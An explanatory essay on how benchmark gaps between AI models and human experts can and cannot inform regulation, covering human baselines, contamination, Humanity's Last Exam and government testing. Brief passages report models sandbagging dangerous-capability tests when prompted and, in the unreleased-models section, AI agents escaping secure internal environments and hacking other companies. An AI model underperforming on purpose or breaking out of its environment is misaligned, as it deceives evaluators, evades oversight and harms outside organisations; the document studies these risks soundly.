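# Using benchmark gaps between AI models and human experts to inform policy: what a capability measure can and cannot tell regulators

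## Benchmarks, human baselines and the gap between them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A well-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of graduate-level questions from many disciplines. For some benchmarks, researchers also give the tasks to people, often specialists, to show how far a model trails or leads them. Lawmakers and regulators now see these scores too. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025), and developers have more obligations for models in the riskier class.

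A figure such as "ten points behind the experts" depends on who wrote the questions, who took the test and what help the model had. Anyone using the figure to make a decision needs to know these details, and describing them takes fairly few terms.

### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the one in the answer key. The score is a count of matching answers, from which readers have to infer the model's reasoning.

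In the review, 43.3% of benchmarks included new handwritten questions and 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found large differences in quality, even among tests that policymakers rely on. Most benchmarks scored highest on design and lowest on implementation.

To run the test, an evaluator sends each question to the model in a set format, collects the reply and passes it to a marking program. The score is usually the share of questions right. Behind it lie settings that rarely appear next to the headline figure: the wording of the prompt, how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and which of them counts. A model can also give different answers to the same question on different occasions. The guidance in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,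 Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is therefore to run several trials per question and keep a full record of the settings. (The network has ten members, among them the United States, the European Union and Japan.)

All of this is easiest with closed-ended questions, such as "How many hydrogen atoms are there in a molecule of methane?", which have one known answer that a program can mark. Open-ended tasks, such as designing a survey of methane leaks, have many acceptable results, so the evaluator needs a rubric (a written list of what earns credit) and either human experts or a second AI model to apply it. When a model does the marking, the network advises evaluators to compare its marks with human marks on a sample.

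Test makers tend to favour questions with an answer key because they are easier to mark. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and fewer than 10% included complete real-world tasks. Their sample stops at 2024, and newer benchmarks do cover remote work and other economically valuable tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But ease of marking still influences test design, and the network warns that automating marking can favour whatever a machine finds easy to score over the ability that the evaluator cares about. Much of the evidence comparing models with experts is about the part of expert work that has an answer key.

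### The human baseline and the gap

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets, under stated conditions, on the same tasks as the AI model. If 20 working chemists average 80% on a chemistry test with two hours and no internet, 80% is the baseline for working chemists under those conditions.

Whom to test depends on what the baseline is for. To compare models with the whole range of human ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in experimental research, instead used 24 researchers with direct experience of its tasks, who were each paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt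 became the baseline.

A model could score far above the average adult with a school certificate and still score far below the better of two prepared specialists. Whether it is "human-level" depends on the benchmark and on the sample of people, a problem that *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises. This is why the definition includes the word "stated". Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, a developer discloses how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they had.

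The benchmark gap is the human baseline minus the model's score. If experts score 80% and a model scores 70%, the gap is 10 points, and a positive gap means the experts scored higher. If a later model scores 85%, the gap is −5 points.

The gap also depends on how the evaluator summarizes the experts' results. Suppose each expert has an 80% chance of answering any question on a chemistry benchmark correctly, and different experts' mistakes are unrelated. A model that scores 70% is then 10 points behind the average expert. If the evaluator instead pairs the experts and counts a question as right whenever either expert answers it correctly, the baseline rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. The gap grows to 26 points, although the abilities of the experts and the model haven't changed.

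### Four ways to close a ten-point gap

Go back to experts at 80% and a model at 70%. A year later someone reports that the gap has closed. At least four different events could lie behind the report (all the numbers here are invented):

| What changed | Experts | Model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| The model improved | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| The model got tools | 80% | 80% | 0 |
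| Weaker experts sat the test | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| The questions leaked | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Three of the closed gaps have identical numbers, so the scores alone cannot separate them.

When the gap between a model and human experts narrows, most readers will assume that the model has improved. This would be the case if a new version got ten more questions right in every hundred, with the same questions and the same test conditions.

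Tools are one part of elicitation, along with the prompts, attempts and computing time that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. For example, evaluators might let a model do its calculations in a programming language instead of in prose. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In mid-2026 the institute added that raising the usual limits on computing during a test also changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

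When adding tools to a model closes its gap with human experts, a regulator worried about misuse can mostly treat the gap as closed, because a determined user can add tools too. The comparison with experts is fair only if the experts had the same tools. Because scores depend on tools, a low score is also poor evidence that a model cannot do something. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger compute budgets and repeated submissions but used only one simple software set-up, and it describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

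The gap between a model and a human baseline can close without the model improving, because the baseline depends on who is on the panel. Suppose a model scores 70% and a panel of experts averages 80%. If a third of a new panel are students who score 50%, and the rest are experts who still score 80%, the new panel averages 70% and the gap disappears. Readers can detect this only if the report gives the panel's qualifications.

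A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, as when someone posts the test and its answers on a website and a developer's software collects that page along with millions of others. Even a partial leak can raise a score substantially. If a third of the questions leak, a model that answers all of those correctly and 70% of the rest will score 80% instead of 70%. Evaluators can check for contamination by testing the model on new, unpublished questions similar to the originals. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops on such a set for GSM8K and think contamination is the likely cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers do not track or disclose contamination, so outsiders often have little other evidence of it.

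The cause of a change in the gap matters most when a benchmark result triggers action. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a legal duty or a company's safeguard begins to apply. For example, a rule might require a developer to hire an outside auditor once its model scores 80% on this test. AI companies' own safety frameworks typically have the same if-then form. Under this hypothetical rule, leaked test questions would trigger the audit just as a real advance would. A weaker human panel would not, because the model's score would stay the same, but it would trigger the audit if the rule applied "once the gap is zero".

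The gap can also stop changing while models keep improving, because a test has a maximum score. If experts score 80%, the gap can never fall below −20 percentage points, however capable the models become. A test is saturated when leading models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them, as when five models all score between 97% and 98% and the answer key has a few errors. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, notes that saturation is not always bad news, because if the test was valid, the task is solved.

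### Three claims from one closed gap

Suppose the evaluator has ruled out a leak, kept the panel the same and given both sides the same tools, and the gap is still zero. People often use such a result to claim that the model matches experts on these questions, that it has the experts' ability, or that it can do the experts' job. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) offers a way to tell them apart, which is to establish what the claim is and what the test covered, then check whether the two match.

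The claim that the model matches experts on these questions is close to what the evaluator measured, but "these questions" can mean two things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Readers usually want the generalized figure, which is less certain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. For example, experts and a model might both score 80% on a 100-question test, with each side getting one right-or-wrong mark per question. If the two scores are independent, the 95% interval around the gap of zero runs about 11 points in each direction. With 1,000 questions, it shrinks to about 3.5 points. (Comparing the two sides question by question would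 usually narrow it further.) A measured gap of zero on the 100-question test is therefore compatible with the original ten-point gap. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of benchmarks.

Saying that the model has the experts' ability means inferring something nobody can observe directly from something an evaluator can count. Salaudeen and colleagues call what is counted a criterion, such as accuracy on a set of chemistry questions, and the ability inferred from it a construct, such as skill at chemical reasoning. The inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, AIME, a school mathematics competition, bans calculators and so uses convenient numbers, which makes a high score weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers.

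Evidence for the wider claim has to come from outside the single test. Salaudeen and colleagues want evidence that the questions cover all the parts of the ability, that scores agree with other measures of it, and that scores do not merely reflect a different ability, such as memorisation. Their running example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Good results there are reasonable grounds for expecting a model to solve textbook linear algebra, but much weaker grounds for crediting it with an expert's mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking.

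Someone who passes a hard chemistry exam has usually picked up the rest of a chemist's training on the way, but it is not obvious that the same holds for a model. When NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, how hard the models found a question was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. People and models may find different things hard, but the data cannot rule out that the writers misjudged their own questions.

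The test can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score that doesn't support a claim about reasoning may still support a claim about how well a model answers exam questions, which is enough for some decisions.

Matching experts on a benchmark does not show that a model can do their job, which also involves working out what the problem is, keeping a project going for weeks and noticing when something has gone wrong. Employers also need consistency, which an average score can hide. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83% each. The models were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the task that used simple tables of data, but less so on the task about logical fallacies.

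The direct way to support a claim about a job is to watch the model do the job, or a fair sample of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, wrote code that worked but still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The code would have earned full marks on a test that checks only whether it runs. A regulator could legitimately rely on a test score instead of watching the work only if researchers had shown that the score reliably predicts performance at work. The regulator would not then need to settle what "ability" the score reflects, but someone would first have to measure performance at work to establish the link.

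Mistakes at this step can have harmful consequences. According to Aspen Digital's 2025 primer on benchmarks, early AI results in radiology may have put people off entering the field. Hospitals still need radiologists, and the shortage got worse.

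## Stating the decision that the measure is to support

The same benchmark score can be good evidence for one government decision and poor evidence for another. A ministry that can fund only one of two AI developers may only need to know which has the better model. A ministry that has to decide whether a model is safe to release learns little from a rival model's higher score, because both models could be dangerous.

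For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. All of them used scores to compare models with each other, but those in product development and policy usually needed more than that before making an important decision. One policy researcher said that informing policy requires understanding "absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities".

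A relative reading ranks models and may also show how far apart they are, while an absolute reading is a claim about what one model can do, regardless of the others. Some decisions don't need a human baseline, but it is one way to get an absolute reading, since an official who has never seen the test can understand "about as good as a working chemist with two hours and no internet".

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, warn that a government could easily set up a measurement body whose results don't inform any particular decision. They advise starting with small pilot projects that serve a clear policy need. In practice, this means writing down what the score has to establish, and the consequences of misreading it, before choosing a benchmark. Governments already use benchmark results in several ways, and both the evidence needed and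 the consequences of error differ a lot between these uses.

### Public reports on the state of AI

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, world leaders wanted a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. This edition makes no policy recommendations.

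The report goes to ministers and officials who will use it for decisions that its writers cannot foresee. Its scores must therefore fairly show what models can do and how fast that is changing, while which model ranks first hardly matters. The 2026 edition states that leading systems match or exceed experts on tests ranging from undergraduate law exams to graduate-level science questions. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. An official in Addis Ababa who remembered only the science scores could badly overestimate how useful a model would be to a local public service.

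Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may come to harm in the meantime. Overrating a score can lead a government to act too early, and underrating it can lead to waiting too long. Old figures make underrating more likely. Their report draws on evidence published before December 2025, when coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. That figure was well out of date by the end of 2026.

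### Comparing national industries

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests Chinese models against American ones. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, trailed the best US models by about eight months. The developer's own results suggested a gap of about two months. Such an estimate requires ranking the models and measuring the distance between them, but it doesn't require a human baseline, and CAISI didn't use one.

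How far China lags the United States in AI matters because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. According to the German broadcaster DW (2026), the lag has shrunk from up to five years to just a few months despite those restrictions. An official who believes the lag is two months may decide that the restrictions have failed, while one who believes it is eight months may want to keep them. A wrong estimate could therefore lead officials to drop an effective policy or keep an ineffective one.

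The apparent size of the lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On PUMaC, a mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

A country's best model is also only one sign of its AI industry's strength. When CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it therefore reported the company's revenue ($105 million in 2025) and market value ($65 billion in July 2026) alongside the model's capabilities.

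How far a model lags behind the best models is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it initial access, though the simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack could be harder. A trade official could take the gap between the models as a comfortable US lead, but it makes no difference to someone protecting those networks.

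### Deciding whom to fund

Procurement is one of the oldest uses of computer benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues trace benchmarks back to standardized comparisons between vendors competing for government contracts. A buyer or funder choosing among applicants mostly needs a ranking, but it has to be based on the quality the money is meant to pay for.

In South Korea, for example, the funder's choice did not match the benchmark results. The government is paying for the development of a national AI model, and in August 2026 it cut the number of competing teams from four to three. Ahn Se-jun (2026), reporting on the ministry's briefing for the Korean news site iNews24, writes that the scoring gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user ratings. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an index by the company Artificial Analysis that combines nine tests, including Humanity's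 Last Exam and GPQA Diamond (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, on the same site).

The startup Motif scored 47 on that index, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31. The ministry dropped Motif, which then objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The three remaining teams each get to use computing hardware worth about 40 billion won.

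Nothing here shows that the index or the ministry was wrong. The ministry accepted that Motif's technology was world-class but rated its model lower on usability, and a different team led each of the three categories. But the weights strongly affected the result. If the ministry converted the index to its 25 points proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth 4 points out of 100, while 5 points separated the top and bottom teams on user ratings. The choice of tests may also have mattered. LG led the first round's benchmarks and came last on the index in the second, although the teams also had newer models by then.

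The ministry also had to address a suspicion that teams had tuned their models to the test. It consulted Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry left the matter out of the scoring. Misreading the results at this stage wastes public money and can get a good applicant rejected, but the applicant at least knows about the decision and can contest it.

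The project's overall goal is less precise. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the goal is to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Whether a model meets that goal depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 would meet it on the mathematics contest, with 100% of GPT-5.5's score, narrowly miss it on GPQA Diamond, with 94%, and fall far short on PortBench, with 56%.

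### Overseeing developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, leaves developers of the most advanced models to design their own ways of managing risk. They have to disclose the evidence behind these practices, and government bodies have the power to verify what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. (Some of its contributors have since moved to AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.)

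An official checking a developer's claim that a model is safe needs an absolute measure of the model's capability. The score has to help establish whether the model could, for example, guide a novice through making a weapon, given the best prompts and tools that a determined user would find. The EU's use of benchmarks to classify models and OpenAI's proposed limits on how far models may exceed people also require an absolute measure.

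If officials underrate a dangerous model, it reaches the public, and if the developer has also published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall it. If they overrate a harmless model, users get a useful tool late or not at all. Even a correct assessment can delay a release. In summer 2026, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

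Hardy and colleagues found that a low score could keep a model out of a product, but a high score did not guarantee that it would be used. That makes sense for a buyer, since a model that fails an easy test will probably fail at harder work. For a regulator worried about misuse, however, a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is a good reason to look more closely, while a low score is not a good reason to stop looking, because better elicitation might have raised it.

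### The case for public measurement

Companies know far more about their AI systems than governments do, and Whittlestone and Clark argue that this gap leads to a lot of bad policy. When a new use of AI surprises officials, they consult experts, which takes time, and lawmakers then write rules in a hurry and without good information.

Governments were unprepared for facial recognition and deepfakes, although researchers had been working on the underlying technology for more than a decade. Officials who had followed scores on public benchmarks such as ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, could have seen that commercial products were coming, and could have funded research into bias or tested the systems before companies sold them. Governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, and they would do worse without these measures, even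 though both are incomplete.

Public measurement can also change what companies do without a new law. In 2018, Gender Shades showed that commercial face-analysis systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM responded by improving its system. A year later, NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments could also rank systems on qualities such as fairness, so that companies compete for the top places and buyers are better informed.

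Clark and his co-author expect that if governments don't measure AI, companies will pay for measurement that suits their commercial interests. They also want the work done largely inside government, because this trains public servants who understand the technology and can advise other departments. Clark was himself working at an AI company, Anthropic, when he made this argument.

More recent advocates put more weight on timing. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because a state that knows too little to write detailed rules can still require companies to produce evidence, and can write better rules later. The paper argues that this approach has become more urgent because, in the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

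A shared figure also makes it easier to argue productively. Because of CAISI's work, people who disagree about the size of DeepSeek V4's lag can go through the list of tests and say which ones they think should count. Otherwise, the debate would have set the company's claims against its critics' suspicions. CAISI also reproduced the company's result on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the model's lower scores elsewhere.

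This benefit disappears if the government keeps its measure secret. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities in August 2026 but decided not to release it. Officials may learn just as much from a secret framework, but outsiders can't check its results or ask why the government ignored them if it does.

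### Doubts about benchmarks as assurance

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of studies that criticise benchmarks, about 110 according to the European Commission's summary of the paper, *AI benchmarking* (2025). The researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but write in their own name. The paper gives a long list of reasons for caution and concludes that benchmarking is currently "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of giving policymakers the assurance they ask for.

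One of their examples is a model that was very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays but turned out to be recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital that bought the model because of its score would have found it least reliable for untreated patients.

Other problems in the review bear directly on oversight:

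- Models can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one study, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their normal scores on harmless ones. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a motive to arrange this.
- Results on many safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. A company can then present a more capable model as a safer one.
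- Some evaluations take weeks or months, and by then the developer may have released another model.
- Popularity is a poor guide to quality. A benchmark can become a standard because it came out together with a successful model, whether or not it suits the purpose that a regulator has in mind.

The available tests also fit poorly with the decisions people face. A study of clinical AI compared benchmarks with the needs medical practitioners had described. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and none existed for the tasks practitioners requested most urgently.

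The review shows that benchmarks can fail in many ways, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how often they do. Eriksson and colleagues began with well-known critical papers, followed the citations from there, and normally left out papers that introduce new benchmarks, so their collection consists of criticism. It also ends in 2024 and doesn't cover the government testing of 2026.

The interviews by Hardy and colleagues show how similar doubts affect people's work. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against it, because of a benchmark. An engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. Another participant described a legal benchmark on which models score between 70% and 80%, and asked whether users could rely on them at that level or should wait for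 95% or 99%, which is impossible to tell from a ranking of the models.

Only three of the 19 participants worked in policy, and the researchers found some participants through others' recommendations, so the study is weak evidence about what governments do. It is better evidence that people who know benchmarks well hesitate to base a serious decision on them. The participants' usual remedy was to build tests closer to the actual use and also have people try the model.

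### How advocates can reply

Someone who accepts all of these criticisms can still favour public measurement. If governments stop using benchmarks, they will mostly have to rely on developers' figures, which have the same weaknesses and come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

A public body can also fix some of the problems. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made a model look good or bad. Two of the nine were tests that it had reason to think no model had trained on. It also controlled the computing budgets and the software around the models. DeepSeek V4 was two months behind on the tests its developer chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's.

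Eriksson and colleagues object to relying on benchmarks alone or primarily, which leaves room for using them with other evidence. They want standard methods for judging which benchmarks to trust, and the Commission's summary of their paper lists criteria including clear documentation, well-defined tasks, real-world capabilities and attention to errors as well as successes. A government with its own testing staff is better placed to make these judgments than one without.

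This reply is convincing for decisions that need a ranking, because unpublished questions and a list fixed in advance address the most obvious ways to distort a ranking. They help much less when a score is read as an absolute level of capability, because even an unseen chemistry exam measures only exam performance. A regulator who wants to know whether a model would help a novice make a weapon needs a more direct measure of that risk, such as an uplift study, which compares people working with the model to people working without it.

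The benchmark can still help officials decide which models get the more expensive testing. A false alarm then leads to a few weeks of extra testing. The benchmark could still miss a dangerous model, so officials would need to set a low threshold and also test some of the models that score below it.

### Models that the public cannot use

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test commercially available AI systems, with no more access than an ordinary customer has. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it excludes unreleased models. CAISI's comparison of the United States and China likewise tracks the most capable publicly released models.

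Unreleased models matter because developers use them internally. Hiscott and colleagues report that in summer 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of internal environments that were supposed to be secure and hacked into other companies. Tests of the products on sale would not have covered the systems the developers were running themselves.

A public benchmark gap is the gap between experts and released models. A company may already have an internal model that closes a ten-point gap. Released models are the right ones to test when deciding which AI tools schools or hospitals should use this year. But to decide what companies may build or run internally, officials need access that customers don't have, and they have to get it by law or by agreement.

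## Judging what a closed-ended academic test measures

Once officials know what decision they face, they need to find out what the available tests measure, and a test's name is a poor guide. Humanity's Last Exam sounds like the last test AI must pass before it overtakes people. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, described it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The Center for AI Safety (a non-profit), Scale AI (a data company) and a consortium of contributors dropped that description and shortened the name to HLE in a revised version of the paper, which *Nature* published in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They still offer the test to policymakers as a common reference point for what AI can do.

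### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers offered academics $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship of the paper, for good questions. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. Each question needed one short answer that specialists would accept and that a quick web search wouldn't turn up. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact answer, such as the number of paired tendons that a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds.

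Contributors first had to try each question on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers approved 2,500 for publication and kept a separate private set to check later whether a model had merely learned the public questions.

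An attempt could be a reworded version of an earlier one, so these figures don't show what share of ordinary graduate-level questions the models could already answer. They do show that the 2,500 questions are the ones a particular generation of models failed, and so are not a typical sample.

### How the filter affects the gap

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, of which experts can answer 70% and a model 60%, and the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The gap is 10 points. The organisers then throw out every question that the model got right. Experts still answer about 70% of the remaining 400, but the model now scores close to zero. The gap has grown to about 70 points, and nobody's ability has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

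The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design. GPT-4o, one of the models used to filter the questions, scored 2.7% on the finished exam. It scored above zero because models answer inconsistently and may get a question right after first failing it. For the same reason, the paper warns that small changes near zero are "not strongly indicative of progress".

The filter only partly explains the low scores. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1's 8.0% on the full exam, so the questions were evidently hard for other models of that generation too. But a score of 50% on this exam wouldn't mean that a model knows half of what experts know, because the filter removed the questions that earlier models could answer.

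### Subjects the score covers and misses

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. The humanities and social sciences make up 9%, and other subjects the remaining 9%.

A total score can hide large differences between models. A model that answers 80% of the mathematics questions correctly and 40% of the rest scores about 56%, as does one that answers 40% of the mathematics questions correctly and 68% of the rest. A university choosing a tool for its mathematicians and a hospital choosing one for its doctors should not treat these models as equivalent. In principle, a model could miss every question in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine and still score 73%.

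The organisers also banned open-ended questions, questions that call for subjective interpretation, and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. The last ban is sensible for a public test, because hard questions about these weapons, published with worked solutions, could help someone build one. But it means the score gives no direct evidence on one of regulators' main concerns. The exam also does not test whether a model can break into a computer network or work unsupervised for days.

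### A gap with only one number

The paper reports "a marked gap" between models and the "expert human frontier", but it gives scores only for the models. Calculating the gap also requires human scores, and neither the main text nor the Methods section reports how any group of people scored on the exam.

The closest thing to a human score in the Methods is a pair of audits. In each, students from top American universities fully worked through a sample of 200 questions. When they flagged an error, they discussed it with the organisers and the question's author until everyone agreed. The organisers used the results to remove or revise bad questions, and they report that experts disputed 15.4% of the answers in the public set. They don't report how many questions the students answered correctly.

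The claimed gap therefore depends on how the organisers collected the questions. Each question has an author who presumably knows the answer, and reviewers who thought it was suitable. In effect, the paper compares one model with nearly 1,000 specialists, each of whom answers only the questions they wrote. This is a reasonable way to think about what experts know collectively, and "expert human frontier" is a fair name for it.

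No individual expert comes close to that standard. The exam is 7% chemistry and 41% mathematics, so a chemist who sat all of it could well score below GPT-5's 25.3%. The gap between expert and model would then be negative. The paper doesn't show whether this would happen, because it includes no human scores for the whole exam.

### Scores from GPT-4o to late 2026

Scores in the *Nature* paper range from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 25.3% for GPT-5, and scores kept rising after that. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 40.4%, and it did better on a corrected edition of the exam that the team also produced.

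South Korea used an index from the company Artificial Analysis to choose between AI developers. In October 2026, the company replaced the exam in that index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Model | Questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Original exam | 2.7% |
| o1 | Original exam | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original exam | 21.6% |
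| GPT-5 | Original exam | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original exam, text only | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Alibaba's corrected edition, text only | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HLE-Diamond | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond | 68% |

Models have certainly improved a lot, but the 43-point gap between GPT-5's 25.3% and Claude Opus 5.5's 68% doesn't measure how much. The two models answered different sets of questions, and the newer set is cleaner.

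The mix of questions has changed as well. Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, while Claude scored 58% on the knowledge half and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Claude's overall lead of four points would have been zero on a test of reasoning alone and eight points on a test of knowledge alone.

### Errors in the answer key

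If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the mark. Most large tests have some wrong keys, but they become much more common when a filter keeps only the questions models fail. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because the models' answers rarely match the key. Faulty questions then make up about 21% of the test.

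The review process wasn't designed to catch all of these errors. According to the *Nature* paper, the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of every solution. The organisers asked the public to report errors after release and checked each report by hand.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

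The exam's organisers replied in the Methods section of the *Nature* paper. They had several experts review each question in a biology, chemistry and health subset, gave the question's author a chance to respond, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. When they counted a question as faulty if a single expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of decisive evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

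This is a good explanation for much of the difference between 29% and 18%. But 18% is still high, even if, as the organisers say, experts often disagree about medical questions. Their other arguments are less reassuring. Some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily confirm in the literature. That makes the answers harder for a model to look up, but it also means an official has to trust the contributor. Some multiple-choice questions also ask for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who expects the literature to fully support the answer may object to a question that works as intended.

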